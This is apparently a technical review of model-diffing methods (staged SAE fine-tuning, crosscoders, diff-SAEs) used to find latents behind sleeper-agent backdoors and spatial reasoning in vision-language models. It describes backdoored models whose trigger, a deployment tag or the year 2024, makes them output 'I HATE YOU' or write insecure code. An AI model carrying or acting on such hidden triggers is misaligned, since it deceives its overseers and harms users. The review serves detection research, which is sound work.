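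Bricken and colleagues argue that Claude missed relevant latents here. The most rotated latent fires on a standard instruction to fill in a function and wrap the result in code tags. In the sleeper-agent prompts, this harmless-looking instruction comes after the year, which a 40-token fragment usually cuts off. In the few fragments where the year was visible, it was 2024. Claude also missed a latent that fires on suspicious-looking web code, including a line that turns on debugging. A third strongly rotated latent, which fires on the start of equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, did seem unrelated.

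The researchers therefore consider the flagged share a lower bound. But the true share could also be lower, because Claude can flag latents unrelated to the backdoor, as the 4% rate in the random samples suggests. Even the instruction latent may have little to do with the backdoor. This could be tested by comparing its activations on prompts that differ only in the year. If it fires just as strongly when the year is 2023, it represents the prompt's template.

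### The same data without a backdoor

A flag from Claude shows that a latent fires on text resembling the sleeper-agent data. It doesn't show that the latent rotated because of the backdoor. To check, the researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude, given the same prompt, flagged 17% of the corner and 3% of a random sample. The four experiments compare as follows:

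| Model | Fine-tuning data | Flagged in the corner | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | "I HATE YOU" | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model, no backdoor | "I HATE YOU" | 17% | 3% |
| Code-vulnerability sleeper agent | insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| Code-vulnerability sleeper agent, full-sized Sonnet | insecure code | 8% | 4% |

The model without a backdoor had a higher flag rate than the sleeper agent tested on the same data. It also had the largest ratio between the corner and the random sample of any experiment in the table. An auditor relying on flag rates would have suspected the clean model more than the backdoored one.

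This can happen because the "I HATE YOU" text alone makes some latents rotate, whichever model reads it, and Claude then flags them because the phrase fills their top examples. The random sample can't correct for this because it measures how often Claude flags latents in general. An auditor needs to know how often the data alone would bring a flagged latent into the corner. Only the control with a clean model can show this, and the researchers report that control only for the "I HATE YOU" data. It is therefore unknown how much of the 17% for the smaller coding model came from the data.

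In principle, the double-cosine rule should have excluded latents that react to the data alone, because they have high D→F scores. A note by Bricken and colleagues suggests why it didn't. They say their control would highlight any text formatted as a human-assistant conversation, including the sleeper-agent data, which made the control harder than it needed to be. So the pretrained model and the base model probably did differ in how they processed conversations, in which case latents for the "I HATE YOU" text could have rotated at both steps without any backdoor. With a control model that had the same chat training as the sleeper agent but no trigger, fewer of them might have landed in the corner.

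Percentages also depend on how many unrelated latents are in the corner. For example, 17% of a corner with 60 latents is about 10, whereas 12% of one with 169 is about 20. A higher percentage could mean more relevant latents or fewer irrelevant ones.

The sleeper agent did differ from the control in what its latents responded to. Its two outliers responded to whole statements about whether the tag was present, while most of the relevant latents in the control responded to single tokens, and some responded to unrelated tokens as well. One control latent fired on the word "HATE", but its top examples also included "my" in a poem and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control latents had also rotated less, so they didn't stand apart from unrelated latents. Steering with them never produced the sleeper-agent behaviour, despite many attempts with different strengths and numbers of latents.

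Steering failed in the control at least partly because the pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with "I HATE YOU", so it had no backdoor for any latent to activate. The failure is consistent with the model being clean, but it doesn't show how well steering would pick out the right latents in a backdoored model. To test that directly, one could steer the sleeper agent with every latent in that model's own corner and count how many produce the behaviour.

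An auditor could also use a clean model to shorten the list of candidates. If the experiments on both models start from the same stage-S dictionary, each latent has the same index in both, and the auditor can set aside the latents that rotate in both. Stages S and D don't involve the fine-tuned model, so the clean model requires only three more training runs, one at stage M and two at stage F. The difficulty is finding a clean model whose fine-tuning was otherwise similar. An earlier release of the same model might work.

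### Sensitivity and false positives

Bricken and colleagues conclude that staged fine-tuning has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds the latents involved in a backdoor but also selects many that are not involved. Researchers therefore need to check each candidate by steering.

Specificity, in the usual statistical sense, is the share of irrelevant items that a test correctly leaves out. The method's specificity is very high, since even if all 169 candidates in the "I HATE YOU" experiment were irrelevant, it would have excluded more than 99.9% of the dictionary. But its precision, the share of selected latents that are relevant, is low. The two can differ this much because relevant latents are rare. If a dictionary of 256,000 latents has 20 relevant ones, a test that wrongly selects one in a thousand of the rest will produce about 256 false positives.

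The evidence for high sensitivity is harder to assess because nobody has a complete list of the latents involved in the backdoor. Claude's flags can't serve as that list. If Claude would flag 4% of the whole dictionary, that is about 10,000 latents, and the corner contained only about 20 of them. It is much more plausible that most flags on random latents have nothing to do with the backdoor than that the method missed nearly everything, since "deception" alone covers a great deal of ordinary text. The better evidence is that the most extreme latents in both of the smaller sleeper agents were clearly relevant, and that steering with the trigger-present latent and the 2024 latent produced the expected behaviour.

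Some of the false positives may come from the SAE fine-tuning itself. The latent that fired on a mixture of text in the "I HATE YOU" experiment seems to be the same one that rotated in the control, and the researchers saw several other latents without a clear meaning recur across experiments.

How much false positives matter depends on how much work it takes to check them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that a safety audit should accept more of them to miss less. They tested several crosscoders on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their design, which reserves some latents for each model, recovered more of the 102 concepts than the alternatives but usually produced more false positives. The list of 169 latents from staged fine-tuning is short enough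 to go through by hand. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) warns that a single comparison between models can produce thousands of latents, of which only a small fraction may matter. Steering each of the thousands would be far more work, particularly when the auditor doesn't know what behaviour to look for.

The same article is generous in citing the staged fine-tuning work as an example of model diffing revealing hidden backdoors. The researchers knew what each backdoor did, trained the SAEs on text that contained the trigger, and told Claude which topics to flag. The experiments show that the method can locate a known backdoor, which is easier than discovering one that nobody suspects.

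### Comparison with crosscoders

Bricken and colleagues also compared staged fine-tuning with the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues had recently introduced. They report that staged fine-tuning was more sensitive and gave their best results so far on isolating sleeper-agent latents. The crosscoder found sleeper-agent latents but didn't separate them from many others that differed between the models for unrelated reasons. As described, this is mainly a problem of precision, and staged fine-tuning has it too. The researchers added that their crosscoder results were preliminary and might improve with further development.

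A 2025 follow-up by largely the same team supported this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared to reduce the competition between shared and exclusive latents. These shared latents had the same decoder direction for both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could fire often and represent much of what the two models had in common. The team used this crosscoder to compare a model trained only to be helpful with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

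The 90% and 12% figures are not directly comparable. The 90% is a share of the latents that the crosscoder assigned to one model, while the 12% is a share of the latents that rotated past a threshold. The crosscoder has one advantage in that it trains on both models' activations from the same text throughout. A latent for the word "HATE" should therefore help reconstruct both models' activations and count as shared. This would keep many of the single-token latents that appeared in the staged control out of the model-specific set.

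In the team's comparisons, however, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. The modified crosscoder didn't remove this symmetry. If it also holds for the sleeper agent, some of the latents about the tag belong to the other model, which has no backdoor for them to represent. The two models may just represent the same text in slightly different ways. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it is still hard to establish that such latents reflect real differences in how the models process information.

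*Delta-Crosscoder* is more sceptical of the modified design. It argues that a narrow change contributes so little to the reconstruction error that a crosscoder keeps using its few active latents for what the models share, and that permanently shared latents don't solve this in practice. Sleeper agents are narrowly fine-tuned, but none of the paper's ten test models is a sleeper agent. The "I HATE YOU" behaviour may also be unusually easy for a crosscoder to detect, because it changes the model's entire output whenever the trigger appears.

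### A replication in a very small model

In *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small model that writes simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it on stories from its own training data. In half of these, they added the DEPLOYMENT tag to the prompt and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". Their sleeper agent had no scratchpad. All the training and analysis took under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

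The team also replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that, instead of comparing two models, take activations from five points in a single model's residual stream: before the first layer and after each of the four layers. Each latent has one activation shared across all five points and a separate decoder direction for each point. The team trained and fine-tuned these crosscoders through the same four stages, using 3,072 latents. A version with half as many gave very similar results. Reconstruction was reasonable overall, with 79% to 87% of the variance explained, but worse in the later layers.

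The main result held up, as latents with both cosines below 0.7 were often relevant to the backdoor. The team classed 71% of the active ones as relevant, counting a latent if all five of the tokens that activated it most strongly came from the tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". Several of the remaining latents responded to words that structure the prompts, such as "Summary:", and the team thought these latents might be indirectly involved in the behaviour.

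The 71% is not comparable with the 12% that Claude flagged in the original experiment. Sleeper-agent text was 1% of the original mixture, but half of the TinyStories examples contained the trigger, so a much larger share of the new text could rotate latents toward the backdoor. The dictionary was about 80 times smaller and described a model with far fewer concepts, which leaves less room for unrelated latents. The team also counted a latent as relevant if it passed their rule in either of the two stage-F dictionaries.

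The rule matters most because it readily counts a latent that fires only on "HATE", the kind of latent that appeared when the original researchers used a model without a backdoor. A latent for the decision to follow the trigger might fail the rule if it fired most strongly on a neighbouring word. The 71% could therefore consist largely of latents that responded to the new text, and the team doesn't report a clean-model control that would show how many. The replication is good evidence that latents connected with the fine-tuning data end up in the corner, even with a different model and type of dictionary, but it adds little to the evidence that those latents reflect a change in the model.

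The most useful addition in Soligo and colleagues' replication was checking relevance separately in each of the two stage-F dictionaries. Relevance tended to follow the matching score. A large rotation at D→F was a strong sign that the latent was relevant in the dictionary that came through stage D, and a large rotation at M→F was a strong sign for the dictionary that came through stage M. Some latents fired on the same tokens in both dictionaries, but others didn't. A latent that became relevant on only one path generally had only one low cosine, so the double-cosine rule missed it.

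## Staged fine-tuning applied to vision-language models

Two papers from the University of Oxford apply staged fine-tuning to a change developers make routinely, training a language model to take images as input. Sleeper agents, by contrast, are artificial test cases, and the researchers who studied them knew what to look for. Naghashyar and colleagues studied one model in February 2026, and Batra and colleagues extended the work to three in August. The two teams overlap heavily, so the later paper isn't an independent check on the earlier one.

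### How a language model takes in images

A vision-language model adds a vision encoder and a projector to a pretrained language model. The vision encoder divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each one. The projector, a small network, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens, followed by the question tokens, through the same layers. In LLaVA-MORE, the model in the February paper, one image takes up 575 tokens.

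Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues trained this model in two stages (*LLaVA-MORE*, 2025). They first trained only the projector, on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and the language model together on instructions about images. PaliGemma 2 uses Gemma 2 2B as its language model. Google instead trained all of PaliGemma 2's parameters from the start of multimodal training, on a billion examples (*PaliGemma 2*, 2024). The third model in the August paper is InternVL3.5-2B, which uses Qwen3 1.7B.

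Fine-tuning doesn't change the language model's architecture, so an SAE trained on the original model can still be applied afterward. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the language model in LLaVA-MORE. The Oxford researchers used one SAE per layer (32 in total), with about 32,000 latents each, and similar public SAEs for the other two models.

### Warm start and token masks

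The researchers ran each vision-language model on 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about pictures. They then continued training the SAEs on the resulting activations. A mask determined which tokens counted towards the loss: only text, only image or all of them. As a control, they also trained SAEs on all tokens from random weights. Naghashyar and colleagues report the share of variance left unexplained on held-out LLaVA-MORE activations:

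| Tokens in the loss | Starting point | Mean over layers | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | base SAE | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| All | base SAE | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Image only | base SAE | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| All | random weights | 0.050 | 0.198 |

The two runs on all tokens differ only in their starting point, and starting from the base SAE reduced the error by about a third. The comparison between text and image tokens is less direct, because the researchers seem to have scored each SAE on the kind of token it was trained on. Text activations resemble those the base SAE was trained on, whereas the projector produces vectors unlike those from ordinary text. The text was also short, at about 64 tokens per pair, and would have been easy to reconstruct if much of it was a repeated prompt template.

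The researchers used the text-only SAEs for diffing because training on image tokens rotates many early-layer latents towards the projector's output, making it hard to tell which latents changed because the language model did. Text tokens can still carry information about the image because they come after the image tokens, and attention heads copy information forward from earlier tokens. But text-only SAEs can't show how the model's processing of the image tokens has changed.

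### Selecting latents that rotate and respond

Naghashyar and colleagues call a latent "adapted" if it passes two tests. The cosine similarity between its decoder vectors in the base SAE and the fine-tuned SAE must be in the lowest 25%, and its "visual energy", its average squared activation on visual questions, must be above a small threshold.

The February paper's appendix explains that the researchers computed visual energy on text tokens only, so a latent that fires on the word "what" in every question scores high even if it doesn't respond to the image. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't separate activity caused by the image from activity caused by the text. In practice, filtering by visual energy mainly removes latents that hardly fire on these questions.

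A quantile rule would also select a quarter of the latents even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, whereas the fixed cosine cut-off of 0.7 that Bricken and colleagues used could select none. On PaliGemma 2, the lowest quarter includes cosines up to 0.881, an angle of only 28 degrees. The noise that Batra and colleagues measured between training seeds could account for many of the less rotated latents, although their ten main spatial latents were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between seeds.

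The adapted set contained about 5% of latents for LLaVA-MORE, 20% for PaliGemma 2 and 13% for InternVL3.5. The rule caps every set at 25%, and a set's size below that cap depends on how many of the most rotated latents also fire on visual questions. The percentages therefore don't show that image training changed PaliGemma 2 four times as much as LLaVA-MORE.

### Finding latents for spatial questions

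To find the adapted latents involved in spatial reasoning, the researchers compared general VQAv2 questions with questions containing words such as "left", "above" or "behind". They measured the share of tokens on which each latent fires in the two sets, written p(general) and p(spatial) here. The August paper requires a gap of at least 0.05 between the two shares and an odds ratio of at least 3, where

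odds ratio = [p(spatial) / (1 − p(spatial))] ÷ [p(general) / (1 − p(general))].

A latent that fires on 2% of tokens in general questions and 8% in spatial ones has a gap of 0.06 and an odds ratio of 4.3, so it passes. One that fires on 0.1% and 2% has an odds ratio of 20 but fails, because its gap is only 0.019. The gap requirement therefore excludes any latent that fires on less than 5% of tokens in spatial questions, however selective it is. If one spatial question in ten involves the relation "behind", a latent that fires only on those questions would have to be active on half their tokens to pass. The latents that pass are probably broader than the single relations that the papers use to label them.

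Some latents might respond to the word "left" rather than to where things are in the picture. To remove these, the researchers replaced the questions with neutral prompts and kept only the latents that still fired. About 60% of the spatial candidates passed. But the neutral prompts still concern arrangement. An example in the February paper is "Describe the positions of objects in the image", and one of the five prompts in the August paper is a request for the relative positioning of objects without naming directions. A latent needs to fire on only one of the five, so a latent for the general idea of position in text could pass without using the image.

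Batra and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the text fixed and changing the image. The activation of the spatial latents fell by 7% on average with another image from the test set, by 8% with a plain grey image and by 13% with random noise. The researchers interpret this as confirmation that the latents are grounded in the image. The latents do depend on it somewhat, but about nine-tenths of their activation remained with the grey image or noise. Latents selected in the same way for reading text in images lost 37% with the grey image, which is much better evidence that they respond to the picture.

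### Whether an index still names the same latent

In a matching test in appendix E.2 of the August paper, Batra and colleagues found that no latent in the PaliGemma 2 dictionaries had moved to another index. This is the evidence for comparing latents by index, but the test covers only one of the three models and compares the latents' directions rather than the text on which they fire.

The same test undermines the paper's own selection rule. The adapted set for PaliGemma 2 has about 85,000 latents, but the test classes only 15,266 of the model's 425,984 latents as rotated or new, so at least 82% of the "adapted" latents are "preserved" according to the appendix. The paper says that its chosen latents come from the rotated tail, and cites as evidence that nine of the top ten are in the lowest quarter of their layer. That quarter is about seven times the size of the rotated class, so being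 in it doesn't show that a latent is rotated.

The comparison between seeds gave a slightly different result, with 0.44% of latents having their best match at another index. This is probably because the two runs had moved away from their shared starting point in different directions. It matters for the full four-stage design, which also ends with two dictionaries trained separately from the same starting point. In a dictionary of 256,000 latents, 0.44% would be about 1,100, many more than the 169 candidates in the "I HATE YOU" experiment.

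### The missing data-only stage

Neither paper has a data-only stage or a model-only stage, so a latent might rotate only because VQAv2 questions differ from the text the base SAE was trained on.

Some of the rotation measured in LLaVA-MORE may come from Meta's chat training, which happened before the model received any images. He et al. trained their SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but AImageLab, the group that built LLaVA-MORE, lists its language model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. PaliGemma 2 avoids this problem because its developers started from Gemma 2 checkpoints that had not been post-trained.

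LLaVA-MORE's two-stage training would have made a data-only stage possible. At the end of the projector-only stage, the language model can already take images but still has its original weights. AImageLab has released that checkpoint. A researcher could fine-tune the SAE on the checkpoint's activations over the 50,000 pairs, then continue fine-tuning on the finished model's activations over the same pairs. The SAE would adapt to the new data and the earlier chat training in the first run, so rotation in the second would come mostly from changes to the language model, although the projector also changes a little between the two checkpoints.

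PaliGemma 2 has no such checkpoint because its language model's weights change from the first multimodal step. The closest substitute would be to run the original Gemma 2 on the questions without their images, which would at least identify latents that rotate because of the wording.

### Removing single latents

The removal tests don't depend on why a latent rotated. If d is the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one, the researchers replace each text-token activation y with

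y − (y · d)d,

which deletes whatever part of y lies along d. Batra and colleagues do this at every layer, to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks as well as to the residual stream, so that later layers can't restore the direction. This removes more than clamping one latent to zero does, because other latents with similar directions lose the part that lies along d. That may be why removing a single direction was enough here, whereas Bricken and colleagues had to clamp groups of latents to suppress "I HATE YOU".

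The spatial test is Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a set of statements about pictures that the model must judge true or false. The researchers tested each latent on statements about the relation that was most prominent in its top examples. The average losses, in percentage points of accuracy, are for the ten strongest latents in the first two models and eight in the third:

| Model | Latents in all layers | Adapted | Left after the spatial filters | Mean loss on VSR |
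|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 1.05 million | 5% | 711 | 10.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 426,000 | 20% | about 1,400 | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 918,000 | 13% | about 2,800 (estimated) | 14.6 |

Accuracy on general visual questions never changed by more than 1.5 points. Removing a latent labelled "right side of" from PaliGemma 2 had the largest single effect, lowering accuracy on statements about that relation by 30.6 points. Removing ten random latents from the same layers changed VSR accuracy by half a point on average and never by more than two.

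The averages are probably somewhat too high, because the paper ranks latents by their VSR loss and reports the top of the list. Some test sets are also small. The loss for the "across from" latent in LLaVA-MORE was 13.3 points on 94 statements, which is 12 or 13 extra mistakes. But the losses are much larger than those from random latents, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

The two papers also describe the LLaVA-MORE experiment differently. Naghashyar and colleagues say they removed each direction at the latent's own layer and, as a control, removed random latents from that layer. The August paper describes removing each direction at every layer, with a control that removes the same latent but has the model judge non-spatial relations such as "has" or "wears". Yet both papers report the same spatial loss, general loss and control figures for all ten latents, to two decimal places,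 so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The random-latent test on PaliGemma 2 is separate and doesn't have this problem.

Batra and colleagues also used removal to test whether their filters were needed. They selected latents from the same PaliGemma 2 dictionary under different rules and compared the changes in accuracy:

| Selection rule | Spatial | General |
|---|---|---|
| Random latents | −0.5 | −0.2 |
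| Question contrast only | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Contrast and neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Contrast, visual energy and rotation | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All filters | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation filter, the rules select latents that the model needs for every kind of question. Visual energy doesn't exclude them, since adding it to the contrast left the general loss at 26.3 points. Rotation therefore seems informative, even with such a lenient cut-off. The −1.0 is harder to explain. About 60% of spatial candidates pass the neutral prompts, so a typical selection made without the neutral-prompt filter should contain many of the same latents and have a sizeable effect. The result may depend on how latents were ranked within each rule, which the paper doesn't explain.

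Removing latents had similar effects on other tasks in PaliGemma 2. Removing the five strongest latents for reading text in images lowered scores on a text-reading benchmark by 16.9 points on average. For unsafe requests, removing the top latent in each of six categories reduced the model's compliance rate by 18 to 28 points. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidate safety latents was 9.7 points. However, removing some safety latents made the model's output collapse instead of making it refuse, and the researchers had to filter out these latents afterwards.

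Steering in the other direction had less effect. Adding one spatial latent's direction to PaliGemma 2 improved VSR accuracy by 2.6 points on average, and adding all ten improved it by 3.7. A standard steering vector, computed from the difference in average activations between correct and incorrect captions, raised accuracy by 9.0 points without an SAE. The paper's largest gain, 12.6 points, came from combining such vectors at several layers with a latent's direction.

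The removal tests are good evidence that the finished models use these directions to answer spatial questions and rely on them much less for other questions. The tests don't show that image training created the directions. A language model trained only on text already has to represent what "above" means, and the vision-language model built from it might use the same direction to describe pictures.

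Batra and colleagues address this by removing the same ten latents from an earlier PaliGemma 2 checkpoint, before instruction tuning. This reduced accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the finished model. Removing two of the latents, for "behind" and "facing", slightly improved accuracy in the earlier checkpoint but reduced it in the finished model. They conclude that the model mostly acquired these spatial latents during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model.

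The earlier checkpoint can't support that conclusion, because it had already trained on more than a billion multimodal examples. The comparison shows at most that the model came to rely on these directions more during the last stage of training. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers chose the ten latents for their large effects in the finished model, so we would expect smaller effects elsewhere. If the earlier checkpoint is worse at true-or-false questions, it also has less accuracy to lose. A better test of inheritance would use the original Gemma 2 without images. If removing the "above" direction makes it worse at text puzzles about which object is above which, the model was already using that direction for this purpose before multimodal training.

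## Training a dictionary on activation differences: the procedure

A diff-SAE needs only one dictionary, which has to represent only what differs between the two models. Staged fine-tuning produces five, and the researcher still has to work out whether a latent rotated because of the model, the text or the training run.

In June 2025, two teams introduced diff-SAEs for comparing base and chat models. One team was Santiago Aranguri, Jacob Drori and Neel Nanda, and the other was Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Nanda. Both teams compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using activations from layer 13 of 26 and the BatchTopK sparsity rule.

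### Building the dictionary

Both models read the same text, split into the same tokens. For each token, the researcher records the two activations at one layer and subtracts:

Δ = x(fine-tuned) − x(base)

Subtracting one activation vector from the other only makes sense if each entry of one corresponds to the same entry of the other. Fine-tuning usually preserves that correspondence because it starts from the base weights and changes them only slightly. Two models trained separately from scratch would not have it, even with the same architecture.

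The diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE that takes Δ as its input and learns to reconstruct it:

f = σ(EΔ + b)

Δ̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

With BatchTopK as σ, the loss is

L = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + αA,

where A is the error that remains when dead latents try to reconstruct what Δ̂ missed. For their BatchTopK crosscoders, Minder and colleagues give typical settings of 512 dead latents in this term and α = 1/32, which are a reasonable starting point here too.

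*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses an L1 penalty instead. Here σ only sets negative values to zero, and the loss is ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) with λ = 0.0001. Because of shrinkage, this version will tend to understate how much each concept changed.

aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit*, a free software package for comparing models, includes diff-SAEs under the name "SAE Difference". It first runs both models over a large body of text and stores their activations, then trains the dictionary. One command selects the method:

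`uv run python main.py diffing/method=sae_difference`

The toolkit's README doesn't recommend values for k, dictionary size or normalisation, so the user has to choose them.

At two bytes per entry, the activations for 200 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B take up about 0.9 terabytes per model. Storing only Δ would halve the total, but later checks compare each latent with the two models' own activations, so it is better to keep both sets. Minder and colleagues needed about eight hours per model to collect activations for their crosscoders on an H100, a data-centre graphics card.

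Training code normally shuffles activations so that each batch mixes many texts and positions, as OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs* describes for its own library. For a diff-SAE, it must shuffle both models' activations in the same order, or Δ will be the difference between activations from unrelated tokens.

Numerical precision also matters more than usual, because Δ is often a small difference between two large numbers. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can only represent multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If an entry is about 100 and fine-tuning raises it by 0.3, the recorded difference will be either 0 or 0.5. Running both models in 32-bit precision avoids this.

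### A worked example with three concepts

Suppose the activation at some token contains three concepts. Their directions u, v and w each have length one and are at right angles to each other. The base model doesn't represent the first concept at all and represents the other two with strength 3. In the fine-tuned model, the strengths are 2, 4.5 and 1.5. Then

x(base) = 3v + 3w

x(fine-tuned) = 2u + 4.5v + 1.5w

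Δ = 2u + 1.5v − 1.5w

| Concept | Base | Fine-tuned | Part of Δ | Latent that would capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 2 | 2u | direction u, activation 2 |
| v | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5v | direction v, activation 1.5 |
| w | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5w | direction −w, activation 1.5 |

Only u is new. The other two latents represent changes in the strength of concepts that both models have, but nothing in the diff-SAE distinguishes the latent for v from the latent for u. Telling them apart requires the base model's activations, which contain none of u and three units of v. The latent scaling ratio ν makes this comparison over many tokens.

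The latent for w points away from the concept's direction because a latent's activation can't be negative. Finding the same concept in an ordinary SAE of the base model therefore requires checking for cosines near −1 as well as near 1. If fine-tuning strengthens a concept in some contexts and weakens it in others, the diff-SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in Gemma's chat model than in the base model, and concluded that chat training amplifies representations the two models share. They also found 109 pairs of latents in an L1 crosscoder, each with one chat-model latent and one base-model latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents mostly fired in different contexts, so the models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. A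 diff-SAE would represent such a concept with one latent for contexts where only the chat model uses it, and another latent pointing in the opposite direction for contexts where only the base model does.

The table assumes that the three changes often occur separately. If they always occur together and in the same proportions, a single latent can capture them all. Its direction is 2u + 1.5v − 1.5w scaled to length one, and its activation is the length of Δ, about 2.92. This reduces the number of active latents from three to one and the L1 penalty from 5 to 2.92, so training will favor it. The merged latent has a cosine of 0.69 with u and 0.51 with v, so it is hard to match with anything in a dictionary of the base model. Narrow fine-tuning may well produce latents like this, since it can teach a model to make several changes at once whenever one condition holds.

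### Choosing a layer and text

Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer for their crosscoders because they expected it to have the richest representations. Software numbers layers from zero, so layer 13 in the Gemma experiments is the output of the fourteenth block.

The difference between the models tends to grow with depth. Kumar measured it at four layers of SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 32 layers, after two kinds of fine-tuning. One updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives the size of the difference as a share of the activations' variance:

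| Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.64% | 0.93% | 2.78% | 5.33% |
| All weights | 0.87% | 1.44% | 3.60% | 5.05% |

A later layer gives the SAE a larger signal, but more of that signal may reflect the words the model is about to produce rather than why it produces them. If there is enough compute, it is worth training one diff-SAE in the middle of the network and another closer to the end.

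The text the models are run on determines which differences the dictionary can learn. Unlike staged fine-tuning, the method doesn't require the original fine-tuning data, but if a backdoor changes activations only when its trigger appears, the dictionary can't learn it from text without the trigger. Minder and colleagues trained their Gemma crosscoders on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of conversations. To study a medical version of Gemma, they combined 50 million tokens of conversations with 39 million tokens of medical text. A similar mixture suits a diff-SAE, since activations should differ most on the specialised text, and the general text shows whether the differences extend beyond that domain.

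The source of the replies in a chat dataset also matters. Minder and colleagues' training conversations contain replies from other models that Gemma's chat model would not have written. To capture behaviour that appears only in the fine-tuned model's own replies, the researcher should have that model generate responses, then run both models on them.

### Tokens the base model never learned

Chat models use special template tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model has usually had little or no training on these tokens, so its activations on them may be close to arbitrary. Δ at these tokens then combines what the chat model learned with the base model's response to unfamiliar input.

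Dropping the template tokens would remove this noise, but it could also remove much of what chat training added. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the latents specific to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens. The researchers also replaced the chat model's layer-13 activations with the base model's on every token except the template tokens. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the unmodified chat model's as those they got by starting from the base activations and adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they were comparing.

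For Llama, they instead replaced the template tokens with line breaks and rows of hash signs, which both models had encountered in ordinary text. They did this because the models' embeddings of some template tokens (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) differed greatly. The replacement makes the comparison fairer, but the chat model no longer receives the format it was trained on.

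A sensible default for a diff-SAE is to keep the template tokens and record what share of each latent's activations falls on them. If that share is close to 100%, the researcher can check whether the latent responds to the conversation's content or just to the token. A latent that fires equally strongly at the end of every message is probably only detecting the template.

The marker at the start of a text is a separate problem because its activations can be extremely large. If Δ is 50 times longer there than on a typical token, its squared error can be 2,500 times larger, and much of the SAE's training will go toward reconstructing that one token. The researcher can safely leave the marker out. These language models process each token without using later ones, so the marker has the same Δ in every text, and the researcher can inspect that single vector directly.

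### Dictionary size, sparsity and scale

Aranguri's team used about 18,000 latents, eight for each of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Dumas's team tried several sizes, down to one latent per dimension. Both teams' dictionaries were smaller than Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoders, which had 73,728 latents because they had to represent everything the two models share as well as what changed.

Kumar compared dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 latents and concluded that the smaller size is enough for detecting a backdoor. At layer 18, both scored 0.40 on how well their best latent picked out samples with the trigger. However, the scoring rule counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could pick out only a quarter of the samples with the trigger, which limited the score to 0.40. Since both dictionaries reached this limit, the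 result can't show whether one was better.

Those dictionaries also trained on 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent in the larger one. That may be enough to find one strong signal present in much of the text, but a general comparison of two models needs far more data.

Dumas's team set k to 100 active latents per token, as in the Gemma crosscoders. BatchTopK is well suited to differences because it can use hardly any latents on a token where the models nearly agree and several hundred on the next, where they diverge sharply. In a crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues started k at 1,000 and lowered it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, a schedule they recommend to prevent dead latents.

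Settings from an ordinary SAE may not work on Δ because its vectors are much shorter. If Δ has 1% of the activations' variance, a typical Δ is about a tenth as long as a typical activation, ignoring their means. Making every vector ten times shorter divides the squared error by 100 but the L1 penalty by only 10, so the same λ makes the penalty ten times as strong relative to the squared error and may switch off most of the latents.

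BatchTopK has no λ but is still sensitive to the initial size of the weights. Minder and colleagues found that this size was crucial for getting their crosscoders to converge, and used an initial length of 1.0 for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. A simple remedy is to divide every Δ by the same constant, chosen to give the vectors a standard average length. The example configuration in Decode Research's *Training SAEs* applies this kind of scaling to ordinary activations.

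Scaling each Δ separately to unit length would be a mistake, because tokens on which the models barely differ would count as much as tokens on which they differ greatly, and the dictionary would fill up with noise.

Normalising the two activations before subtracting them can introduce false differences. Suppose the base activation is 4p and the fine-tuned activation is 4p + 3u, where p and u are orthogonal unit vectors. The true difference is 3u. The activations have lengths 4 and 5, so after normalisation they become p and 0.8p + 0.6u, and the difference becomes 0.6u − 0.2p. The concept p now seems to have weakened, although fine-tuning didn't change it.

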